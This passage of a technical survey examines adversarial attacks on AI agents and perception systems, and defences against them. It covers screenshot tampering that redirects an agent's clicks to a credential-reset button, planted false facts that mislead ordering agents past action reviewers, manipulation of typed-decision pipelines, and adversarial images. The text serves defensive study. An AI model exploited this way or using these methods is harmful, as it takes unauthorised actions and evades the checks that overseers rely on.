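where e_actual is the item at those coordinates on the real display and e_perceived is the item the model meant to click.

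This definition is broad enough to include a model mistakenly clicking "Save" instead of "Print", which gives nobody new access. A count based on it would therefore include many harmless slips.

Liu and colleagues name three causes. The model may misjudge where a button is, even without an attacker. Somebody may alter the screenshot before it reaches the model, which is an injection attack. Or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click, for instance because a new window opens under the pointer. Models take between a fifth of a second and tens of seconds to choose an action, so the screen often has time to change.

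To show that an attacker could exploit an altered screenshot, the researchers built a mock dashboard for a security team, with ordinary buttons for analysts and a restricted one for resetting credentials. Their program swapped the restricted button with "Acknowledge Alert" in the screenshot, using the dashboard's own graphics so that nothing looked wrong. A model looking for "Acknowledge Alert" there would return the coordinates of the reset button on the real dashboard. When the researchers clicked at those coordinates, the dashboard opened its credential-reset dialog.

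In this test, a script, not a language model, supplied the coordinates that a model would presumably have chosen. The test ended at a confirmation dialog, so it did not show an agent completing a reset. The attacker must also already control the runtime, and could then send clicks directly without deceiving the model. The altered screenshot mainly helps hide the attack, because anyone who reads the log later will find a routine decision and a screenshot that supports it, unless the company also separately recorded the real display.

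### How often agents click on the wrong thing

Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack would blend in with ordinary mistakes because agents miss their target in 56.7% of actions. They attribute this figure to Jia and colleagues, whose paper reports task completion, tool use and step counts but doesn't measure how often actions miss their target. The figure probably comes from the overall result for Claude 4 Sonnet with tools, which completed 43.3% of the tasks and so failed 56.7%.

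An agent can fail a task for many reasons, such as choosing the wrong tool or running out of steps. Claude 4 Sonnet also took about 20 steps per task on average. If every step had to succeed, and each failed independently with probability p, the chance of completing a task would be

(1 − p)²⁰

With p = 0.567, this is less than one in ten million. A p of about 4% gives the completion rate that Jia and colleagues observed. The true rate of failed steps could be higher, because agents correct some of their mistakes. In one example from the paper, an agent tried to convert a picture of a receipt under the wrong file name, received an error message, listed the folder's contents and found the right file. But the paper gives no reason to think that more than half of all clicks are wrong. If wrong clicks are much rarer than that, an attack that causes many of them would be easier to notice.

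Liu and colleagues also argue that better models will not remove the problem. Their evidence is the accuracy of models from 2024 and 2025, which is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Newer benchmarks also set longer tasks, so rare mistakes accumulate. *OSWorld2.0* consists of 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. If such a workflow needed 500 clicks and an agent misplaced one click in 1,000, the agent would have a 39% chance of misplacing at least one.

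### A check outside the agent

Liu and colleagues propose a separate program that inspects each click before the operating system receives it. The program compares the patch of screen around the click with reference images of permitted and restricted buttons and finds the closest match. It also compares the model's stated reason for the click with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, it blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

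The patch has to come from the real display, because the altered screenshot would show the harmless button at those coordinates.

| Test | Cases | Wrong or dangerous clicks blocked | Correct or safe clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock dashboard | 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real screenshots, simulated clicks | 1,040 | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour | 13 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
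| Identical grey buttons | 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second test is the most informative because it used 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The check missed 12.6% of the wrong clicks, or about 98 of 780, and rejected about 29 of the 260 correct ones. It did worst in applications with small, similar toolbar icons, such as Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint.

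Three quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, a far higher share than in normal use. If only 4% of an agent's clicks were wrong, then out of 1,000 clicks the check would block about 35 of the 40 wrong ones and 108 of the 960 correct ones, so three out of four blocked clicks would be correct. An agent making 20 correct clicks in a row would have only about a 9% chance of finishing without a block, if blocks are independent.

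The check scored perfectly in the OS-Harm scenarios, but Liu and colleagues report that only one of the seven clicks it blocked was a mismatch between the model's intended target and its actual one. It blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, whatever the reason for pressing them. For the same reason, it stopped the agent from sending a legitimate email and from deleting files that the user had asked it to delete.

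With the grey buttons, the image comparison caught none of the ten dangerous clicks and the comparison of reasons caught all of them. But the stated reasons openly described harm, such as sending stolen passwords or keys to an outside server. A deceived model would give an innocent reason, because its input makes the action look harmless. On the mock dashboard, the comparison of reasons let through two clicks of this kind, and the image comparison caught them only because the restricted button looked alarming. If that button had been plain grey, both comparisons would probably have passed them. The grey-button test did not include dangerous clicks with innocent reasons.

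Liu and colleagues list other limits of the check. It cannot evaluate text that the agent types, such as an email or a terminal command, or detect a harmful plan made up of harmless clicks. It might not recognise buttons or intentions unlike those in its reference collections. It also does not address harmful requests that the agent carries out correctly, and the researchers did not model an attacker who crafts inputs to fool the check itself. The collections have to suit the workplace. When the researchers built the text collection from a different benchmark, the check blocked every safe instruction.

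### False facts instead of false instructions

An agent can read text correctly and still form false beliefs if an attacker wrote it. In prompt injection, the attacker's text contains an instruction. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a paper by three NVIDIA researchers, studies attackers who instead give the agent a false fact and let it draw its own conclusion.

The paper's main example is a food-delivery agent. A user asks it to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform returns a list in which Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. The platform sets the ratings, but each merchant can write tags to describe its food. If the owner of Attacker Noodles uses the tags to tell the agent to order there, a program that reviews the agent's actions can recognise the instruction and block the order. If the owner instead writes in the tags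 that the platform now rates the restaurant at 4.9, the agent may accept the claim and order from Attacker Noodles. The reviewing program then approves the order because the restaurant appears to be the highest-rated one, as the user asked.

Kariyappa and colleagues call this a state-corruption attack. The server-room door opened for Owen in much the same way, because the system applied a correct rule to a false name. The merchant's claim would break the researchers' rules even if it were true, because merchants have no authority to report platform ratings.

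Ordinary tool responses rarely record who wrote each part. PIPES adds this information and runs two tests on each response before the agent receives it. The first checks whether each piece of text contains the kind of information that belongs there; a tag may describe a dish, for example, but not give a rating. The second checks whether a less trusted source contradicts a more trusted one, as the merchant's 4.9 contradicts the platform's 3.9.

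For structured data such as restaurant listings, developers specify in advance what each field may contain and who controls it. Ordinary code checks numbers and fixed choices, and a language model checks free text against these rules. Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so for these the language model also takes into account why the agent opened them. If the agent opened an inbox to get a GitHub login code, PIPES checks that the text is a login code and that the mail program confirms GitHub sent it. In the experiments, PIPES removed any text that failed either check. A company could also show a warning, block the whole response or ask a person.

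The researchers tested PIPES on 195 attacks in six groups of tasks. Three groups came from VitaBench (food delivery, in-store services and travel booking) and three from AgentDyn (shopping, software projects and daily life). The attacker controlled one piece of a response and had ten tries to make the agent carry out a chosen action. A language model wrote each attempt, and after each failure it could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table gives average results for agents running on Google's Gemma 4 31B.

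| Defence | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Reviewing each action | 38.6% | 3.3% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes hidden instructions | 19.1% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 17.9% | 5.0% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 92.5% |

PIPES reduced average attack success across the six groups from 84.7% to 2.3%, and only four of the 195 attacks still worked. Reviewing each action helped much less on VitaBench than on AgentDyn, perhaps because a false fact in a restaurant listing leads to the kind of action the user requested. The slightly higher score on ordinary tasks with PIPES is probably due to chance, since each AgentDyn group has only 20 tasks and one task changes the group's score by five percentage points.

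Attacks on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded 21.6% of the time without a defence and 1.1% of the time with PIPES. Luna was harder to mislead than Gemma without a defence, although it scored lower on ordinary tasks (84.0% against 90.6%). However, on VitaBench the researchers reused the attack points and goals they had chosen from Gemma's runs, so an attacker who prepared specifically for Luna might do better. Gemma also wrote the attacks in every test, and a more capable attacker might get past PIPES more often.

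PIPES does not test whether a statement is true. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it is the expected kind, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trustworthy. A merchant could therefore tag a very spicy dish as "mild", and the user who asked for mild noodles might get it. The signed reports in the drone study had a similar weakness.

The system also depends on good descriptions of the fields. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to publish these, but for the tests they had to prepare them from documentation and harmless examples. The screening language model can miss violations or remove acceptable text. The study did not test attackers who coordinate false claims in several places or who compromise the tool or the record of who wrote what. Such an attacker could make a claim about the rating appear to come from the platform.

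### Jev and typed decisions

Some software uses a language model for only one decision at a time. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, is built for this. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an application sends Jev a question and a description of the case, called the state. Jev returns the probability that the answer is yes, a choice from a fixed list, or a score on a scale. A support department might ask which team should handle a complaint, and a bank might ask whether to approve a transfer. The application's own rules then turn the answer into an action.

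Jev cannot write free text, so an attacker cannot make it pass hidden instructions to the next program. Its answer always has the right form, but it still depends on the state and the question, which other programs usually prepare.

*DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when Jev answers correctly but one of the programs working with it does not do its job. One program extracts facts from a record, another writes the question for Jev, and a third interprets the answer. The attacker controls the output of one of these programs but cannot change the original record, the company's policy, Jev or the final rule that selects the action.

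In one study, the records described people who needed a valid credential, such as a permit to operate a machine. The attacker moved an expiry date later by up to five days in the extracted facts. Jev correctly found that a person with the altered date was eligible, so the application approved someone whose permit had expired. A log of Jev's requests and answers would contain a sensible question and a correct reply, so an auditor would have to check the original record to find the error.

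Changing the question or the interpretation also led to wrong approvals. The final rule treated "yes" as approval, so the attacker changed the question to whether permission should be withheld. Jev correctly answered "yes", and the application granted permission. In the remaining study, the attacker reused an answer that had been correct when Jev gave it, before an update made the person ineligible.

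Each attack required a different check. The application had to compare the extracted facts with the original record, confirm what "yes" would mean to the final rule, or make sure that the answer belonged to the current request. These checks stopped the attacks they were designed for, although comparing facts with the record also led the system to reject some valid decisions. Each study used only 12 invented cases, and Dong and colleagues did not show how an attacker would gain control of one of the programs. The studies show that such failures are possible but do not estimate how common they are.

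Some applications add outsiders' comments, such as customers' replies to a support ticket, to the state, so an attacker may not need to control any program. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) investigated whether such comments could change Jev's decision without adding any facts. This condition matters because new facts can make a changed decision correct. When they checked 125 successes of an earlier attack, they found that 99 had relied on new facts.

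The attack used one language model to write comments that reinterpret what is already in the record. Another model, which was not given the correct decision, discarded any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, claimed authority or told Jev what to answer. In one example, two comments presented a jibe in a sarcastic review as praise, and Jev changed its rating from negative to neutral. The attacker could add up to ten short comments, query Jev up to 100 times per case and see the probabilities it returned.

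On three benchmarks, the attack overturned 34.7% of the decisions Jev had got right. It overturned between 47% and 67% on five other models of the same type. An attacker who saw only the final action, or could query the model only a few times, would probably do worse.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues have the application ask the model to decide again without the outsiders' comments. Let s₀ be the original record, A the entries from people authorised to supply facts, and U everyone else's. The application compares

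d(s₀ + A + U) with d(s₀ + A)

where d is the model's decision. If the two differ, it keeps the second and holds back the change. This blocked every attack the researchers replayed and needed at most one extra query. It also resists attackers who know how the defence works, because nothing in U can affect the decision that the application keeps.

That guarantee can delay the response to a real problem. If a customer without authority to supply facts reports a double charge that the record does not yet show, the application cannot act on it until an authorised source confirms it. PIPES is less strict and would let a merchant's tag influence an order as long as the tag only describes the food. Deciding again also depends on the record and the authorised entries being accurate. It would not have stopped the attack on the expiry date, because the false date was among the facts the application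 trusted, so Jev would have approved the permit both times.

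## Can the error be caught at the perception stage?

The defences for drones and software agents mostly checked the data around the model rather than changing the model itself. Engineers can also change the classifier so that fewer adversarial inputs fool it, or change its output so that the decision stage can separate doubtful labels from reliable ones. Some of these remedies only lower the attack success rate in tests, while others come with a mathematical guarantee whose conditions an attacker may be able to break.

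### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the software attacks its own training images. For each image, it searches for the small change that increases the loss most, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image. The aim is to

minimise E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The search usually takes several small steps along the gradient and trims the change back to the permitted size after each one, a method called projected gradient descent. These extra steps make training much slower.

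RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. In the leaderboard's 2020 rankings, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained network from 2018 classified 87.14% of unaltered images and 44.04% of attacked ones correctly.

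*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model in each test. The last column shows how much less accurate robust models were, on average, than ordinary networks of identical design on unaltered images.

| Images and permitted change | Unaltered images correct | Attacked images correct | Average loss |
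|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change (L2) up to 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each value by up to 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), each value by up to 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The newest of these models dates from 2024. The paper also gives a higher average loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, but this figure includes approximate matches between designs. At least one of those matches appears to use an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10, so the lower figure is more reliable.

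Models have become considerably more robust since 2018, but when images are altered in ways people would hardly notice, the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of them and the best ImageNet model misclassifies 38%. These figures include any wrong label, not just the one an intruder would need, as well as mistakes the models make without an attack.

Robustness also falls quickly as the limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel rises. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one adversarially trained network correctly classified 23.78% of attacked CIFAR-100 images at a limit of 8/255 and 4.13% at 32/255. The larger limit is only about an eighth of the range from black to white, and printed glasses or a sticker on a road sign can change the pixels they cover by far more.

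### What a certificate covers

Testing a classifier against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a method that works with large networks.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A change that is small compared with the noise cannot shift the vote very much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would receive at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the label stays the same for every change up to the radius

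R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

For example, if black is 0 and white is 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers a shift of about 0.0015 in each value, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the radius, so the certificate does not cover a sticker or a pair of glasses.

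A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the matcher mistakes Owen for Marta, smoothing may certify that no tiny change to his picture would alter that answer. The software estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. More noise can give a larger radius, but it makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

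### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning is meant to remove an attacker's change before the classifier receives the image. The software might compress or blur the image, or use a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. This can work against fragile attacks, such as the "bugs" that Crawford and colleagues undid with small rotations and colour shifts.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step, c, can search for a change δ that fools f(c(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). If the cleaning step provides no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a similar function that does. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one conference, including one based on input cleaning. Seven of the nine depended on making the gradient hard to use, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. *Evasion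 Attacks* (2026), a small study designed for students to reproduce, therefore treats simple preprocessing as only a partial mitigation.

This kind of test is called adaptive evaluation because the attacker knows the defence and adapts the attack to defeat it. A recent defence that adds "dummy" classes shows how much difference this makes. The classifier has two outputs for each real class, such as "cat" and "dummy cat". Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the software reports as "cat". AutoAttack searches for a change that moves the picture out of "cat", and the easiest such change moves it into "dummy cat", so the software still reports "cat".

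The defence classified 58.61% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that lowers the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat" together. It reduced accuracy to 29.52% with the same permitted change of 8/255.

A robustness score from any one attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better attack can lower it. RobustBench uses a standard attack because adaptive evaluation, which tailors the attack to each defence, takes a lot of time and nobody can standardise it. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts to keep its scores meaningful. A buyer should be especially wary of a good score for an unusual defence that nobody has tried to break.

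### The reject option

A classifier with a reject option can withhold an answer when its output is too uncertain. The system then passes the case to a fallback, such as a badge reader or a guard. The simplest version rejects every input whose highest score is below a threshold. This reduces ordinary mistakes, because a face in bad light often produces a low score, but it also sends more cases to the fallback.

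A confidence threshold offers much less protection against an attacker, because an attacker searching for an adversarial input is already trying to raise the score of the chosen label. If the door's threshold is 0.88, the attacker can keep improving the image until it scores 0.95, higher than Marta's 0.91. MITRE suggests that abnormally high scores should also trigger a further check, but an attacker who can see the scores could then stop at 0.91.

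Large commercial models make confident errors of this kind too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that slightly altered images can make models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 describe something other than what a person would see. For instance, a model could confidently name the wrong person in a photograph. In hundreds of attempts to cause misidentification or get sexual images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Safety training does not help here, because the model's answer matches what it has wrongly recognised.

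### Sets of labels with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To set this up for the server-room door, the company could collect 99 labelled photographs that it did not use for training. For each one, it calculates an error value, for example 1 minus the score of the correct label. It takes the 90th smallest of these values as a cutoff. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose error value is no higher than the cutoff.

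The guarantee requires the new photograph to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that any order of the 100 photographs would be equally likely. The error value of the new photograph's true label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even for a poor classifier, although its sets will usually be larger. The possible labels must include "not on the list", or the set could never contain a stranger's true label.

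The company could set the door to open only when the set contains "Marta" and nothing else. But the 90% guarantee would not apply to an attacker's image, which is not exchangeable with the 99 photographs because the attacker chose it to give the true label a very low score. Its error value could be the largest of the 100 every time, and the set might then contain only "Marta".

The rate is also an average over ordinary visits. If 80% of visits take place in good light and the sets are right for 97.5% of those, they could be right for only 60% of visits in dim light and still reach 90% overall. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) uses randomised smoothing to extend the guarantee to attacks of limited size. This makes the sets larger, which would leave Marta waiting at the door more often.

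### Passing uncertainty to the next stage

A set of labels helps only if the perception stage passes it to the decision stage. The car's planner could not use the 45% chance of a rock because that figure never reached it. For a measurement such as distance, the perception stage can pass on a range instead.

*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating this range from the network itself. The method assumes that somebody has altered the image by at most δ and calculates η, the largest error this could cause in the network's estimate. It then calculates every state the machine could reach over the next few steps if its estimates were wrong by up to η, and checks that all of them are safe.

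Suppose a delivery robot estimates that a kerb is 3.0 metres away, and it needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the error bound η is 0.4 metres, the kerb is at least 2.6 metres away and the robot can still stop in time. If η is 0.6 metres, the kerb could be only 2.4 metres away, so the robot should already be slowing down. An attacker who stays within δ can't invalidate the error bound by making the false estimate look more certain.

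In an early demonstration, Wang and colleagues calculated bounds for a small network whose output is close to 0 for even handwritten digits and close to 1 for odd ones. In one version, the bounds allowed an average error of about 0.1 in either direction and a maximum of 0.29 across 100 images. They tested the safety calculation in a separate example, so they did not show the whole method working on one machine. They also assumed that the network is exactly right when nobody alters the image, but no one can guarantee this for a camera system on a road. Calculating tight bounds is much harder for large networks.

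### Two checks that fail together

A company could also require two classifiers to accept a visitor. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that beat both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If 60% of the inputs that beat one also beat the other, the share is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%

The second check then lets through 12 times as many attacks as the company expected. Requiring both checks also turns away more legitimate users. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of them independently, about 4% (1 − 0.98²) fail at least one. Admitting visitors who pass either check would reduce wrongful rejections to 0.04% but let through 9.75% of attacks, assuming the checks fail independently.

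Two classifiers that learned from similar data are likely to fail on the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models without access to the models' internals. They prepared each image against several public models at once, a technique proposed in 2016, and the images also worked against the commercial models. An attacker who expects two face matchers can similarly search for an image that fools both.

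The company would probably gain more from a check that uses different information, such as a depth camera or a badge, than from a second matcher working on the same picture. It still has to try the same attacks on both checks to measure how often both miss the same one. It can't calculate this from the two vendors' separate miss rates, just as separate miss rates weren't enough for the warehouse truck's camera and lidar.

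### A crop inspection that fails safely

Two models can also work in sequence. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) presents such a cascade, built from 23,804 photographs of maize taken on small farms in Kenya for an insurance scheme. A small model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If this is at least 50%, a second "expert" model decides whether drought or weeds caused the damage. Otherwise the software reports a healthy crop, so a farmer whose losses the first model misses might receive nothing.

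The researchers added random rather than adversarial noise to the small model's copy of each test photograph to imitate a poor camera sensor, while the expert model received a clean copy. With the noise, the share of photographs sent to the expert rose from 85.6% to 96.8%, and the share of damaged crops that the small model caught rose from 96.9% to 99.7%. Unlike a reject option, the cascade still gave an answer in every case.

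The small model correctly labelled 45.5% of healthy crops as healthy with clean images but only 11.0% with noisy ones. The expert model cannot correct these errors, because it has no "healthy" label and always reports drought or weeds. In a separate test with clean images, the cascade missed 58 of 2,616 damaged crops and falsely labelled 526 of 955 healthy ones as damaged. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% reduced the false labels to 293 but increased the missed cases to 178.

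This protection works only if the expert model gets a clean copy of the photograph. A poor sensor would normally degrade both models' copies, because they come from the same photograph. When Hagbe and colleagues added the noise to both copies, the expert's F1 score for drought fell from 0.89 to 0.57. The F1 score combines missed and false detections, and its best value is 1.

The result is also less stable than the 96.8% suggests. The paper also reports 92.6% for the same combination of a noisy first copy and a clean second one, with the share of damaged crops caught almost unchanged from the clean test. The small model sends a photograph on when it rates damage as likely, not when its confidence is low. In these tests, noise happened to raise that rating. An attacker who wanted a damaged crop to pass as healthy would look for a change that lowers it, so that the expert model never receives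 the photograph.

### MITRE's list of mitigations

MITRE's entry for CWE-1039 recommends several of these remedies, including adversarial training, multiple models, input cleaning, and uncertainty estimates that trigger human intervention or fallback software. The entry does not specify how much protection each gives, or against what kind of attacker. The list also omits certified robustness and adaptive evaluation.

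One of the mitigations MITRE lists is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. This can make the second network's probabilities so extreme that the gradient almost disappears, leaving standard attacks with no direction to follow. Its inventors reported that it cut attack success from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, changed the function that the attack optimises and succeeded every time. MITRE still listed distillation when it last revised its mitigations in April 2025, eight years later. It classes distillation as a defence to apply before data reaches the model, although distillation changes how engineers train the model.

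MITRE also says that pruning, which removes a network's less important weights, has shown resilience to attack. The 2020 rankings on RobustBench include a pruned network that classified 57.14% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. But its developers combined pruning with robust training, so the result does not show that pruning alone protects a network.

Returning less detailed outputs does not stop an adversarial image prepared on a similar model. Some defences instead alter the scores before returning them, to mislead anyone using the scores to search for an attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best of these defences.

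To detect attacks, MITRE suggests watching for sudden drops in accuracy and checking that inputs resemble the training data. But a single intruder with one good image would hardly affect the door's accuracy, and an ordinary photograph of Marta would look much like the pictures the matcher was trained on.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not set a minimum robust accuracy or require a particular defence. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans may also help provide robustness, so a company need not rely on the classifier alone.

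These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under certain EU safety laws.

Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as one-to-one checks of a selfie against a licence. The system at the server-room door without a badge searches a whole list of faces, so that exclusion does not clearly cover it. However, the Act defines remote identification as working without people's active involvement, and its recitals exempt checks made solely to give someone security access to premises. The door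 system is therefore probably outside the entry too, while a camera that identifies people as they walk through a station would probably be inside it. Driving software in ordinary cars falls under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not apply to it directly.

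## How can a system limit what a wrong classification unlocks?

None of the defences at the perception stage stops every attack, but a company can still limit what an attacker gains from a false label. Suppose a recognition system unlocks the server room at any hour for anyone it identifies as Marta. An intruder who is mistaken for her once can then reach the servers. If the door also required her badge, he would need to have the badge as well to get in.

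### Four principles from 1975

Security engineers faced this problem long before they used face matchers, because ordinary programs also contain undiscovered mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of the principles apply to the server-room door.

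A system with fail-safe defaults grants access only when someone has explicitly permitted it, so it refuses any request that nobody has considered. The door opens only for people on a list and stays shut when the matcher cannot identify a face. If the company instead kept a list of banned people, the door would open for everyone else, and a banned visitor would only have to avoid being recognized. A list of permitted people also brings mistakes to light sooner, because an employee left off it will complain, while someone left off a list of banned people can enter and has no reason to report the error. But fail-safe defaults do not keep Owen out, because the matcher misidentifies him as someone on the list.

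Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. It reduces what an intruder gains from a false match, though it does not make false matches rarer. If Marta looks after two cabinets of servers, a match to her name could open only those two. The agent that clears alerts for her could use an account that can acknowledge alerts but not reset credentials, so the monitoring page would reject a misplaced click on "Reset Credentials". The drawback is that somebody has to work out what each job needs, and Marta has to ask for help when a third cabinet fails at night.

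Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. For example, a controller that leaves the lock open for 30 seconds after a match will admit whoever walks in behind Marta. They also noted that complete mediation needs a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". A face matcher is not foolproof, so a door that checks every entry can still admit Owen.

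Separation of privilege means that access requires two keys, held separately, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. At the door, these could be a badge and a face. A second matcher working on the same picture would be a poor substitute for the badge, because one image may fool both matchers. Suppose an attacker can obtain a working badge in 2% of attempts and has the 67% chance of a false match calculated earlier for five tries. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in falls to about 1.3%. The true figure might be higher, since someone close enough to steal Marta's badge can probably also take good photographs of her.

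### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story". A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

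Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission for SYSX, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

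Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Let (o, r) be the right to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when a user lacks (o, r), a deputy has it, and the deputy performs o on r as a consequence of the user's request. At the door, Owen is the user, the controller is the deputy, and o is opening the server room. Gallo argues that capabilities prevent this within a single step, but that a chain of programs needs a further rule. If Cᵢ is the authority available at step i, then

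Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so no step can use authority that was absent at the start, and each step must also prove its link to the one that caused it. If Marta asks her agent only to clear alerts, C₀ contains the right to acknowledge alerts and nothing else. No later program could then use her right to reset credentials for that request, whatever the agent believed it was clicking.

Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the links and leaves their construction to other work. The model also begins after authentication, so if the face matcher mistakes Owen for Marta, C₀ is drawn from Marta's authority and every later step is valid. The rule therefore limits the damage when the system misreads a screen, but not when it matches a face to the wrong person.

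### What NIST allows a face to unlock

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's rules for signing in to US government services over a network. The rules do not cover entry to buildings, so they apply to the server-room door only by analogy. They allow only limited use of biometrics, partly because a face is not secret and partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

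| Subject | Limit | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor | Biometrics "only be used as part of multi-factor authentication with a physical authenticator" | Access with a fake face alone |
| False match rate | "one in 10000 or better for all demographic groups" | Most chances of getting in by luck, including with victims from a group the matcher handles badly |
| Fake detection | Required for faces; fewer than 7% of impostor attacks should succeed | Most prints, screens and masks |
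| First cap on failures | Five in a row, or 10 if fake detection meets the requirements | Quick trial and error |
| Delay after the first cap | "at least 30 seconds before each subsequent attempt" | Speed |
| Overall cap | 50 failures in a row, or 100 with fake detection; biometric sign-in is then off | Long searches on the live system |
| Camera, if a central server compares faces | The server must authenticate the sensor or device before capture | Injection from an unknown device |
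| Voice | No voice comparison at all | Any use for a cloned voice |
| Alternative | A non-biometric option must always be available | Nothing directly |

Most of these are requirements, but the 7% limit is only a recommendation.

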